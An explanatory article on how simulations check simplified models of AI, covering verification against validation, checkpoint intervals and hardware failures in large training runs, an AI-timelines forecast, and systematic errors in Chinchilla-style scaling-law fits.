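# Testing simplified models of AI training, deployment and progress by simulation

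## What simplified models assume, and what a simulation can test

Engineers, economists and forecasters use mathematical models to answer questions about AI that are hard to settle by direct experiment, such as how often a training run on thousands of chips will break down, how much a larger system will gain from more data, and when AI systems will do most of the work of AI research. Many of these models are analytic, meaning they are simple enough to solve with a formula or a short numerical calculation. A closed form is an explicit formula that gives the result without stepping through time or drawing random numbers.

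Researchers can also find an answer by simulation. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws many random histories, or many random values for the model's inputs, and the researcher estimates the answer from the distribution of results. A discrete-event simulation jumps from one event to the next (a failure, a repair, a restart), and an agent-based simulation follows many separate actors and their interactions. Researchers often run a simulation to check an analytic model. How useful the check is depends mostly on where the simulated histories come from. If the program draws them from the model's own assumptions, the check can reveal a mistake in the algebra but not whether the assumptions are true.

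### Why people use small models

One reason to use simplified models is speed. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a discrete-event simulator of failures in the computer clusters that train large AI systems. The paper grants that analytic methods are much faster than simulation, but objects that their speed comes from simplistic assumptions.

Forecasters also use simplified models to see what drives the answer. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa forecasts when AI will take over AI research and development. The AI Futures Model had already addressed this question in detail, using 33 parameters. Kwa's model has 8, and he built it and wrote it up in about 15 hours. He accepts that a complex model can be more accurate, but it can also be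 more sensitive to its modelling assumptions, harder to understand, and more prone to overfitting, where a model with many adjustable parts reproduces accidents of the data. In the AI Futures Model, a single parameter, which governs whether progress on longer tasks speeds up over time, could move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. With 8 parameters, a reader can vary each one in turn and see how the forecast date changes.

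Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, advises that a model should be as simple as possible while still meeting its purpose. Whether an omission is acceptable therefore depends on the question the model is meant to answer.

### The usual simplifications

Five simplifications turn up again and again, often several in the same model.

- Independence: one event carries no information about another. An engineer multiplies the failure chances of a thousand chips as though no two of them shared a power supply.
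- Homogeneity: all tasks, machines or actors share the same rate or probability. A forecaster gives every research task the same chance of automation next year, whether the task is fixing a bug or choosing what to study.
- Constant rates: what holds now goes on holding. A planner assumes that a server which has run for a year is no likelier to fail tomorrow than a new one (a "constant hazard", or memoryless failure).
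- A mean in place of a random quantity: an operator budgets for the average number of breakdowns a week, although most weeks have none and a few have dozens.
- An average in place of many actors: a model of competition between AI developers contains one typical developer, and so has no leader and nobody trying to catch up.

Replacing a random quantity with its mean can cause a surprisingly large error, though it looks like the most harmless of these simplifications. In METR's model, AI systems automate a fraction *f* of research tasks, humans move to the rest, and research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Suppose *f* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Its mean is 0.7, which gives a speed-up of 3.3, but the two possible speed-ups are 2 and 10, which average 6. Because the formula curves upward, the high case adds far more than the low case takes away, so averaging *f* first underestimates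 the expected speed-up by nearly half.

Assuming that all servers are alike causes a different kind of error. Pattabiraman and colleagues observe that a small share of servers fails repeatedly, because of manufacturing faults and similar causes, while the rest fail rarely and at random. Their default settings make 15% of the servers bad, with a systematic failure rate five times the random one, so roughly half of all failures come from that 15%. A model that gives every server the average rate will still get the total number of failures about right at the start of a run, but it can't help decide when to remove a server for good, because in that model a server that has failed four times is no more likely than any other to fail again.

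### Verification and validation

Simulation researchers distinguish verification from validation. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) defines verification as checking whether the programmed model behaves as its users believe it does, and validation as checking whether the model represents a system adequately for the model's purpose. For an analytic model, verification covers the algebra as well as the code. A formula passes verification if it follows from its assumptions, even if those assumptions are unrealistic.

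The field took a while to distinguish verification from validation. Sargent and Balci recall a 1966 textbook that used the two words interchangeably, and a well-known 1967 article by Naylor and Finger that had "Verification" in its title but described validation methods. Fishman and Kiviat clearly defined both terms in a 1968 paper on simulation statistics.

Validation always involves a tolerance. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes it as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the model's prediction, and the model's intended use determines that tolerance. Sargent wants developers to write the tolerance down before they start building the model or very soon after. He also warns that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another.

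An early case from Sargent and Balci's history shows how a model's assumptions can be tested one by one. Around 1972 Harold Anderson, an IBM employee writing a doctoral thesis under Sargent, studied how an interactive computer should schedule jobs from many terminals. The standard analytic tool, a queueing network, usually assumes that service times follow an exponential distribution, which implies a constant hazard. Anderson's measurements from a working machine at IBM supported another common assumption, that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, but the service times had long tails and varied far more than an exponential distribution allows. He therefore replaced the analytic model with a simulation. Comparing the simulation with data from the machine exposed a programming error in the scheduling rule of the machine's own operating system.

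A simulation can also rest on assumptions that have not been checked against real data. Pattabiraman and colleagues present their simulator as a way to answer questions without simplistic assumptions, but they still list seven assumptions, including constant failure rates, exponentially distributed failures and independent repairs. They chose the exponential distribution because it has only one parameter, and they note that users could easily replace it. Their parameter values are hypothetical, and they report no comparison with the records of a real cluster. Their finding that 32 servers beyond the minimum are enough spare capacity for a job on 4,096 servers therefore describes the simulated cluster, and they caution that it may not hold for other configurations or failure rates.

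Tests of AI models fall into five kinds, which differ in where the right answer comes from:

1. Random draws against a formula. Both sides rest on the same assumptions, so a mismatch exposes a slip in the algebra or the code.
2. Made-up data with a known answer. A researcher generates data from chosen parameters and tests whether a fitting method returns them, which statisticians call parameter recovery. The exercise tests the method, on data of the kind the researcher thought to make up.
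3. Real training runs. Here a prediction meets networks that somebody has actually trained, usually small ones, and it can fail for reasons that nobody wrote into a program.
4. Records of deployed systems, or human participants. These come closest to the conditions in which people want to use the model, and they are slow or expensive to collect.
5. Forecasts whose answer is not yet known. Forecasters can change one input at a time to see how far the result moves (a sensitivity analysis), compare their model with other models, or start it at an earlier date and compare its output with what happened since (a backcast).

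Kwa would like to backcast his model by running it on data from before 2026, but he thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025 and that automation is the main thing he models. Sargent's general view is that when nobody can observe the system, high confidence in the model is usually not possible.

### Ten subsystems and one shared cause

A small example shows why a match between random draws and a formula supports so little. A training run makes progress on a given day only if all ten of its subsystems (power, cooling, network, storage and so on) work, and each works with probability 0.95. If the subsystems are independent, the chance of a good day is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a single cause, such as a shared power feed, makes them all work or fail together, the chance is 95%. Inspecting the subsystems one at a time can't distinguish these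 cases, because each subsystem has the same record in both.

Suppose someone checks the 60% by simulation. For each of 10,000 days, the program draws ten separate random numbers and counts the day as good if all ten fall below 0.95. The share of good days comes out close to 59.9%. The standard error, which is how far the share typically strays by chance, is the square root of 0.599 × 0.401 / 10,000, or about half a percentage point. About nineteen in twenty such simulations will give a share between 59% and 61%.

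That half point is sampling error, the gap between the result of a finite number of draws and the result of endlessly many. More draws shrink it, and simulating a million days brings it down to a twentieth of a point. Model error is the gap between what the assumptions imply and what is true. If the shared power feed is real, the model error here is 35 points. Running the simulation for longer doesn't reduce it, because the line of code that draws ten separate numbers builds in the independence assumption.

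Real cases tend to lie between these extremes. If a shared fault takes everything down on 3% of days, and the subsystems otherwise fail independently, at a rate that leaves each one working on 95% of days overall, the chance of a good day is 79%.

The direction of the error also depends on the question. Assuming independence is cautious when a run needs all ten parts, because it overstates the chance of failure. If the run instead had ten backups and needed only one, the same assumption would greatly understate the risk. It would put the chance of losing all ten on the same day at about one in ten trillion, when the shared cause makes it one in twenty.

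One year of records showing which subsystems were down on which days would be enough to tell whether the failures are independent or have the shared cause. Two given subsystems would fail on the same day about once a year if failures were independent, and about 18 times a year if they had the shared cause.

Forecasters face the same problem when they sample parameters as engineers do when they sample failures. METR samples the basic parameters of its model independently. Its note also concludes that near-complete automation would arrive after 2036 only if two things both happened: AI capability converted slowly into automation, and returns to software research diminished steeply. If each had a 10% chance, to take an illustrative figure, the late date would have a 1% chance if they were independent. It would have a 10% chance if both reflected some common difficulty in AI research and always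 occurred together. Sampling more trajectories would not show which assumption is right.

### A simulation presented as validation of a theory

Margondai and Mouloua's January 2026 preprint, *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, shows how easily the two kinds of check can be confused. They try to explain why an AI system's explanations sometimes help people decide and sometimes hinder them. They propose that explanations use up mental capacity, that this wears down a person's sense of control (their "autonomy"), and that people stop using the system when their autonomy falls far enough. They write in the abstract that Monte Carlo simulations "validate theoretical predictions".

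The theory treats autonomy, *A*, as a quantity that drifts and jitters in proportion to its current size, a process known as geometric Brownian motion:

d*A* = μ(*I*) *A* d*t* + σ *A* d*W*

Here *W* is a continuous random walk, σ sets the size of the random fluctuations (0.20 in their calculations), and μ is the drift, which depends on the amount of explanation *I*:

μ(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05 *I* − 0.01 *I*²

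With little explanation, the drift is positive and autonomy tends to grow. The drift turns negative when the level of explanation rises above about 1.5. A person disengages when *A*, which starts at 1, falls to a boundary *B*. Margondai and Mouloua set *B* at 0.9 minus 0.1 for each item the person can hold in working memory, so a capacity of four items gives a boundary of 0.5.

They chose this process partly because it gives closed-form formulas. Average autonomy at time *t* is *A*₀ exp(μ*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting value, and the expected time to disengagement is ln(*A*₀/*B*) / (σ²/2 − μ). Under heavy explanation (*I* = 4), the drift is −0.26 and the expected time is 2.48 units, or about 25 minutes on their scale.

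They then simulated 5,000 paths per condition and reported that all five of the theory's predictions held. Average trajectories matched the closed form to within 2%, and disengagement times to within 7%. The study had no participants, and a guide to the figure mentions "simulated user behavior". The article does not explain how the program generated the paths, and the code is available only on request.

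The simulation almost certainly drew its paths from the theory's own equation, because it closely reproduces both the mean and the spread that the theory predicts. For heavy explanation, the simulated disengagement time averaged 2.49, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The article does not print a formula for the standard deviation, but the standard theory of this process supplies one: the square root of ln(*A*₀/*B*) σ² / (σ²/2 − μ)³. With the article's parameter values, this also comes to 1.12. Chance could easily explain the gap of up to 2%, since the article's variance formula implies that an average over 5,000 such paths, at the end of the simulated session, has a standard error of about 1%.

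The agreement is therefore verification. It indicates that the algebra and the program derive the same result from the same assumptions, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether anyone's sense of control behaves this way. If the signs in the drift were reversed, so that explanations raised autonomy, a correct program would match the new formula just as well. The finding on working memory is similar. Margondai and Mouloua report that each extra item adds about 0.76 time units of engagement and take this to confirm their prediction, but the gain follows directly from the boundary they defined.

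The exercise is incomplete even as verification. Sampling error in the disengagement times should be around 1%, so a 7% gap probably has a numerical cause, such as a program that checks each path only at fixed intervals and misses some boundary crossings. Other printed results do not follow from the equations. With no explanation, the formula gives an average autonomy of 2.72 at time 10, but the article's table has 1.27. With heavy explanation, the formula gives 0.07 and the table has 0.45. Another table shows 89% of people with average working memory disengaging before time 10 under heavy explanation, but the equation implies more than 99.9%. A systematic comparison of formula and output is meant to catch such discrepancies.

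Margondai and Mouloua do say elsewhere in the article that the match on disengagement time confirms "mathematical consistency", and that the framework still needs empirical validation. *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026) provides some human evidence on the broader idea. In that study, 557 students faced a series of business decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. Half saw a brief statement and half saw six to eight bullet points of reasoning. On a five-point scale of perceived autonomy, the group with detailed reasons averaged 3.73 and the other group 3.84, a small difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Among students who scored high on openness to experience, those given detailed reasons averaged higher, at 3.95 against 3.89.

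This supports the general claim that detailed explanations can lower a sense of control, at least slightly and for some people, but it does not test the equation. The students rated their autonomy after each decision, but the published comparison averages those ratings instead of tracking them over time, and the experiment did not measure working memory. The effect was also about the same for routine and complex decisions, which is some evidence against the proposed mechanism, since one would expect harder decisions to add to the mental load.

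A direct test would have to follow people through a session. Margondai and Mouloua suggest asking participants to rate their sense of control every 30 seconds, fitting exponential curves to the ratings at different levels of explanation, and recording when each person gives up on the system. They report that a study now under way varies the complexity of explanations and measures working memory and autonomy over time.

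## Failures in large training runs: formulas against random draws

Hardware failures interrupt the largest training runs every few hours, and operators have to decide in advance how to limit the damage, so they need formulas for these failures. Engineers can check such a formula against random draws and then against the breakdowns that operators log.

### Why one chip can stop a run

Developers train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), usually eight to a server. In the most common arrangement, groups of GPUs each work on a different portion of the data. At the end of every training step, they combine their results and all apply the same update to the model. The next step can't begin until every group has contributed, so one failed GPU leaves all the others waiting. Developers usually respond by stopping the whole job and restarting it on healthy machines.

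The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other numbers it needs to resume. After a failure, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since that checkpoint.

Suppose each chip fails at a constant rate λ, independently of the others. The chance that one chip survives for a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*), and the chance that all *N* survive is the product, e^(−*N*λ*t*). The cluster as a whole therefore also fails at a constant rate, *N* times as high, and its mean time between failures is

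*M* = 1/(*N*λ)

*Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, takes its failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B. That run had 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At this rate, a single GPU would run for nearly six years between failures on average, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every half hour, and a cluster of a million every three minutes.

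Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, examined 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs in total. For jobs on more than 32 GPUs, the mean time between failures was roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of GPUs. But the failure rate per GPU differed between the clusters, at one per 30,000 GPU-hours in one and one per 82,000 in the other (6.5 and 2.34 per thousand server-days). The 1/*N* pattern is weak evidence for a constant hazard, because average failure rates add up in much the same way even when failures bunch together in time.

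### How often to save

Let *T* be the working time between checkpoints and δ the time for which training pauses to save one. Saving costs a fraction δ/*T* of the working time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval and so destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*. The total cost is

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

Frequent saves make the first term large and rare saves the second. The derivative, −δ/*T*² + 1/(2*M*), is zero when

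*T* = √(2δ*M*)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly interval, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who refined it in 2006. With a mean time between failures of 56.2 hours and a five-minute save, the best interval is √(2 × 0.083 × 56.2), or about 3.1 hours. Saving and lost work then each take up 2.7% of the time, or 5.4% in total.

The overhead changes little near the optimal interval. Doubling the interval to six hours raises the overhead only to 6.8%, and an operator would have to overestimate *M* fourfold to make that mistake. The formula also ignores the possibility of several failures before the program reaches the next checkpoint. Epoch AI derives an exact optimum for memoryless failures that accounts for this, which is 3.01 hours in the example instead of 3.06. The gap widens as failures become more frequent and *M* approaches δ.

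### Meta's formula for productive time

Kokolis and colleagues wanted to know what share of a run's time goes into progress. They define the effective training time ratio as productive running time divided by all the time for which the job was either running or waiting in the queue. Saving checkpoints, restarting and repeating lost work all count as unproductive. For a long, high-priority run that hardly queues, they approximate the expected ratio as

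(1 − (*u* + *T*/2)/*M*) / (1 + δ/*T*)

where *u* is the time a restart takes. The approximation requires *u* + *T*/2 to be much smaller than *M*. When all the losses are small, it is close to 1 − δ/*T* − *T*/(2*M*) − *u*/*M*, which subtracts the Young/Daly cost and a charge for restarts. That charge doesn't contain *T*, so a slower restart wastes more time but leaves the best interval where it was.

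A job on 4,096 GPUs at the worse cluster's failure rate would fail about every 7.2 hours. If a save and a restart each take five minutes, the best interval between saves is 1.1 hours and the expected ratio is about 85%.

The paper reports in one sentence that the approximation was accurate to within about 5% in a Monte Carlo check, even for long hypothetical jobs on 8,000 GPUs. It does not describe the draws beyond saying that they were used to compute "the various expectations involved". In the derivation, those expectations belong to a model in which servers fail at one fixed rate, failures are uncorrelated, queueing times all come from the same distribution, and a failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints. The draws very probably followed these rules. If so, they test only the shortcuts in the algebra, such as calculating the ratio from average losses instead of averaging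 the ratio itself.

For memoryless failures, one can measure most of the shortcuts' effect without any draws. If failures can also strike during saves and restarts, the expected time to complete one interval is exactly

*M* e^(*u*/*M*) (e^((*T*+δ)/*M*) − 1)

For 8,192 GPUs, with five failures per thousand server-days and five minutes each for saving and restarting, this gives a ratio of 80.8%, and the approximation gives 81.1%. The two results are close enough that any serious error at this size has to come from the assumptions.

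Kokolis and colleagues also compared the formula with real runs that had the highest priority and lasted at least 48 hours. The two agreed fairly well, though runs on more than 1,024 GPUs did better than predicted because they spent less time than average in the queue. This check is more demanding, but it tests only the interruptions and waiting times. The researchers had no reliable record of how long saves and restarts took or how often each job saved its state, so in both the prediction and the "measured" ratio they assumed that saves and restarts took five minutes each and that jobs saved at the Young/Daly interval. The comparison therefore could not have shown whether checkpoints took longer than expected.

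They then projected a run on about 12,000 GPUs, two-thirds of the larger cluster. To keep the ratio at 90%, either the failure rate would have to fall from 6.5 to about 1 per thousand server-days, or the pause for a save would have to shrink to around ten seconds. Without either improvement, the formula gives 74% for five-minute saves and restarts. A ten-second pause would probably need asynchronous checkpointing, in which the GPUs keep training while the data travel to storage, but the formula describes the classical method, in which the GPUs stop. A failure during an asynchronous save sends the run back to the previous checkpoint, and the *T*/2 term omits that loss.

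### What the records do to the assumptions

The assumption of a constant failure rate did not hold in Meta's logs. On the larger cluster, the 30-day average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days within a year, as a driver bug appeared and disappeared and a few servers developed bad network links. For a job on 4,096 GPUs where each save takes five minutes, the best interval between saves would have ranged from 1.8 hours at the lowest failure rate to 40 minutes at the highest. Some of the variation came from measurement, because each new health check exposed faults that had probably existed before.

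The servers also differed in reliability. Kokolis and colleagues identified 24 "lemon" servers on the larger cluster, 1.2% of the total, that repeatedly caused jobs to fail but did not fail the standard health checks for long enough to be caught. Detecting such servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

They also point out that storage problems can make failures coincide with checkpoint writes. A run that fails while saving loses nearly a whole interval of work. If every failure happened this way, the fraction of work lost would be *T*/*M*, and the best interval would be √(δ*M*), about 30% shorter than the Young/Daly interval.

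The 56.2 hours in the worked example come from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters. The report covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on a cluster of 504 GPUs, with 480 used for the run at a time. Over 1,294 hours of training there were 23 abnormal stops, which destroyed an average of 0.98 hours of work each. The program saved about every 2.2 hours for most of the period, so the formula predicts an average loss of 1.1 hours, which looks close to the reported figure.

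The average loss was close to *T*/2, but the individual losses were not spread evenly, which the model assumes they are. Operators deliberately ended some runs shortly after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes, while unexpected failures later in the interval lost two to three hours of work. An operator who used 0.98 hours to budget for hardware failures alone would probably set aside too little.

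Saves on this cluster paused training for an estimated 18 to 32 seconds, much less than Meta's five minutes, so the best interval between saves was 45 to 60 minutes. During the main phase the operators waited about three times that long, which raised the overhead only slightly, from a minimum of 1.3% to 2.2%.

Recovery wasted far more time than lost work did. Loading the checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average. When people restarted the job by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours, more than three times the average loss of work. The longest was 53 hours, because some failures came at night or at weekends. Automatic retries that succeeded had a median downtime of 1.9 hours, though there were only four of them. The Young/Daly cost has no term for any of this recovery time.

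Failures also clustered. After one run had trained for 25.4 hours, the software tried to restart it 30 times in a row and failed each time. Lablup attributes most of the unsuccessful chains of retries to software or network faults that restarting did not fix. If the hazard were constant, with a mean of 56.2 hours between failures, a half-hour attempt would have about a 1% chance of failing, and 30 failures in a row would be practically impossible. Some models of AI agents working on long tasks also assume a constant hazard.

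Pattabiraman and colleagues built a simulator that still assumes that failure rates stay constant over time, but it includes a minority of bad servers and sends broken ones away for repair while spares take their place. They varied 14 inputs and found that only two had a significant effect on training time, namely the time to recover from a failure and the time to take over a spare server that is busy with another job.

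The importance of recovery time fits Lablup's experience, but the rest of the result is hard to reconcile with arithmetic. The time lost to recovery is the number of failures multiplied by the time each one takes, so the failure rate should matter too. At the lowest random failure rate in the paper's sweep, 4,096 servers would fail about 20 times per day of running, and at the highest about 205 times. With 20 minutes per recovery, the job would take 1.3 times as long as it would without failures at the lower rate and 3.8 times as long at the higher. This simple calculation exposes a discrepancy, but the paper has no graph for the failure rate, so readers can't tell whether the cause is an error in the 2,500 lines of code, an error in the description, or some feature of the simulated cluster that the calculation leaves out.

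### When restarting takes longer than working

In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that restarts will come to dominate on clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. They project that the time all the GPUs take to set up communication with one another again after a global restart will grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, *N*. Since the time between failures shrinks as 1/*N*, the ratio of restart time to time between failures grows as *N*². At 600,000 GPUs they assume a failure every five minutes and a restart that takes an hour. Even if nothing failed during the restart, such a cluster would work for five minutes out of every 65. By the same scaling, restart time would equal the time between failures at about 170,000 GPUs.

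They replace the Young/Daly interval with a rule from earlier work by Saxena and colleagues, in which restart time does affect the best interval:

*T* = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(*M* + *u*))

With a one-minute save, five minutes between failures and a one-hour restart, this rule gives 12.4 minutes, while Young/Daly gives 3.2. The results differ because this rule maximises the share of time for which the system is available, and counts repeated work as downtime, during which nothing can fail. A long restart then makes repeated work a small part of each cycle, so long intervals seem to add little downtime. If memoryless failures can also happen during repeated work, restart time enters the exact formula given earlier only through the factor e^(*u*/*M*), which multiplies the total by the same amount for every interval and so does not change the best one. A 12.4-minute stretch would also finish without a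 failure only about one time in twelve.

In practice Lee and colleagues apply the rule where it makes little difference, because their proposal prevents most failures from causing a restart. It gives copies of each portion of the data to several groups of GPUs, and when a group fails, the survivors take over its share. A global restart becomes necessary only when every copy of some portion has gone. With *G* groups and *r* copies, the average number of failures before that happens is roughly

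(Γ(1/*r*)/*r*) × *G*^(1−1/*r*)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For 600 groups and eight copies this is about 254 failures, or 21 hours at one every five minutes. Over that span the two rules for the interval give 53 and 50 minutes.

Their checks of this theory separate the two kinds of error unusually well. Monte Carlo draws matched the formula for the number of failures to within about 1%. They then ran a discrete-event simulation of 600,000 GPUs, replacing memoryless failures with a Weibull distribution whose shape parameter, 0.78, came from a 2009 study of high-performance computers. A shape parameter below 1 means that the failure rate is highest at first and then declines. The chance of a failure within the first tenth of the average gap between failures is 17%, compared with 10% under a constant failure rate.

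With few copies of the data, the simulated runs took longer than the theory predicted because early failures piled up and forced more global restarts, but with many copies they did better than predicted because groups that have dropped out can't fail again. Random draws based on the theory's own assumptions would have shown neither effect. The simulated cluster was hypothetical, though, and each setting ran only three times. At its best, the method took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for full replication of the work. Runs that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps.

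### Will failures limit the size of training runs?

Epoch AI concludes that they will not. It estimates that the Llama run could save its state in about 2.4 seconds, that the best interval between saves was about four minutes, and that saving and lost work together took up 2.1% of training time. With the same model and storage, the time between failures would shrink to the time a save takes at about 70 million GPUs. If the GPUs keep copies of one another's state in their own memory, a save takes 0.32 seconds and the limit rises to 560 million. If models grow along with clusters, the limit reaches 94 billion or more, depending on how network capacity grows.

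This conclusion depends little on the failure rate. Each limit is inversely proportional to that rate, so using the rate on Meta's worse cluster would lower the limit of 70 million to about 42 million, still far beyond the size of any expected cluster.

The memory method also needs the copies to fail independently. For Epoch's example of a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, its formula predicts that all copies will be lost in about one run in 32,000 with two copies, and one in 140 billion with three. (The article prints 533 and 2.3 billion, which overstate the risk by a factor of 60.) If the copies share a rack, a power failure there can erase them all, which makes these figures meaningless. But the analysis includes an occasional checkpoint in remote storage for such disasters, so a shared failure would lose only the work done since that checkpoint, which is tolerable if it happens rarely.

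The cost formula's main weakness is that it leaves out recovery time. Epoch AI estimates that reloading the Llama checkpoint from storage takes about five minutes. With a failure every three hours, that adds 2.8%, more than the 2.1% that the formula counts. If recovery still takes five minutes on larger clusters, it equals the time between failures at 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of the 70 million. At the failure rate of Meta's worse cluster, this happens at about 350,000 GPUs. The article estimates that four large technology companies together have the equivalent of more than two million H100 GPUs, so a cluster of that size is easy to imagine.

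The article proposes keeping spare servers ready, about 480 for a million GPUs, and letting a replacement copy its state from another GPU's memory. This removes most of the wait for storage, but it still takes time to find the faulty machine and reconnect the rest, and Lee and colleagues expect that time to grow with the cluster. Their own proposal assumes that surviving groups can reconnect in a tenth of a second, which they support with measurements on hundreds of machines. If reconnection is that fast on clusters a thousand times larger, a failed server causes only a brief interruption and Epoch's conclusion holds. If every failure instead forces a global restart of roughly an hour, runs that depend on checkpoints alone will stall at well under a million GPUs, however quickly they save.

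## Scaling-law fits tested on made-up data with a known answer

Before starting a training run on thousands of chips, a developer has to decide how large the model should be and how much text to train it on. Trying several versions at full size would cost too much, so researchers train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extrapolate. An error in the fit may not show until the developer has spent the budget for the large run.

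Parameter recovery offers a cheap test of the fitting method, because made-up data require no training runs.

### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which people usually call the Chinchilla paper after the language model it introduced. The formula predicts a model's loss *L*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

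*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, at rates that depend on α and β. Some theories derive such power laws from the way networks learn, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five numbers *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β to the results of training runs. Anyone who extrapolates the formula assumes that these numbers stay the same at larger scales.

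Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations (FLOP), so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. Substituting *D* = *C*/(6*N*) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β

At this point, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens. Combining the condition with the budget makes *N*^(α+β) proportional to *C*^β, and so

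*N*\* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D*\* ∝ *C*^(α/(α+β))

where the asterisks mark the best values. Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the token exponent 0.34/0.62, or 0.548. With ten times the compute, a developer should use 3.5 times as many tokens and 2.8 times as many parameters.

The Chinchilla paper estimated these exponents in several ways. In Approach 2, researchers pick a few compute budgets and train models of different sizes on each. For each budget, they plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola, and take its minimum as the best size. They then plot the logarithm of the best size, or of the matching token count, against the logarithm of the budget, and fit a straight line whose slope is the exponent. In Approach 3, they fit all five numbers to all the runs at once.

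Approach 2 needs only simple fits, and its users include DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek, according to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether the method gives the right answer even when the data are perfect.

### Perfect data, wrong intercept

They started with a symmetric surface, on which α and β are both 0.31. They calculated noise-free losses for 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP. The sizes ran from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it. Approach 2 recovered the slope and intercept of the line to within the computer's rounding error.

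Next they changed only the surface, using the published Chinchilla values. The fitted slope was still right, at 0.548, but the intercept was wrong. In the line log₁₀ *D*\* = *b*₀ + *b* log₁₀ *C*, the true *b*₀ is −0.555 and the fitted value was −0.578.

Czech and colleagues report the intercept's gap of 0.0227 as an error of 4.1%, dividing it by the true intercept's size, 0.555. This percentage means little because the intercept is a logarithm, so its value depends on the units. If tokens were counted in billions, the true intercept would be −9.555 and the same gap would be an error of 0.2%. The effect on the token count doesn't depend on units. Since 10^(−0.0227) is 0.949, the fitted law recommends 5.1% too few tokens at every budget, and therefore 5.4% too many parameters. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, it gives 3.83 trillion tokens instead of the optimal 4.04 trillion.

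The error comes from the shape of the curve. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of *N*/*N*\*, so that the best size is at *x* = 0. Expanding the formula along a fixed budget shows that the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to

*x*²/2 − (α − β)*x*³/6 + smaller terms

When α equals β, the cubic term vanishes and the curve is symmetric. When α is larger than β, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is always symmetric, so the lowest point of the best-fitting one is shifted towards larger models.

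For 15 evenly spaced sizes between *N*\*/*k* and *k* times *N*\*, the shift in *x* is roughly

0.114 (α − β) (ln *k*)²

The budget doesn't appear in this expression, so every parabola is off by the same factor, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The expression does include the square of the range of sizes, so sampling more widely makes the error worse, because the cubic term is larger far from the minimum. Sampling from half to twice the best size gives a token error of 0.3%, while sampling from a sixteenth to 16 times the best size gives 5.1%. On a more lopsided surface, with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, Czech and colleagues found errors of 1.7% and 23% for the same two ranges. Real experiments usually use a range between these two.

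These simulations centred their samples on the best size, but in real experiments nobody knows that size in advance, so the samples may not be centred on it. To isolate this effect, Czech and colleagues returned to the symmetric surface and centred every budget's samples on three times the best token count. The slope was again correct, but the recommended token count was too high. This time the narrowest range did worst, because few of its samples lay near the minimum.

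Off-centre sampling is more serious when the offset changes with the budget. If the samples are centred on the best token count at the smallest budget but drift to three times the best count at the largest, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows the further the fit is extrapolated. On the lopsided surface, this drift produced token errors of up to 35% at 10^24 FLOP. Czech and colleagues see signs of both off-centre sampling and drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, though they judge this by eye.

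The range of compute budgets can also affect the fitted exponent. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) studies a solvable model in which, in theory, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.5. Fitting the exponent with another of the Chinchilla paper's methods gave 0.51 over one range of budgets and 0.58 over a narrower one.

### What a wrong split costs

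A token count that is 5% off sounds expensive for a run costing tens of millions of dollars, but it wastes very little, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. Czech and colleagues measure waste by finding the smaller budget that would have reached the same loss with the best split. From the Chinchilla formula, the wasted share of the budget is approximately

(α + β)/2 × (ln *r*)²

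where *r* is the chosen token count divided by the best one. With the Chinchilla exponents, being 5% short of tokens wastes less than a tenth of a percent of the budget.

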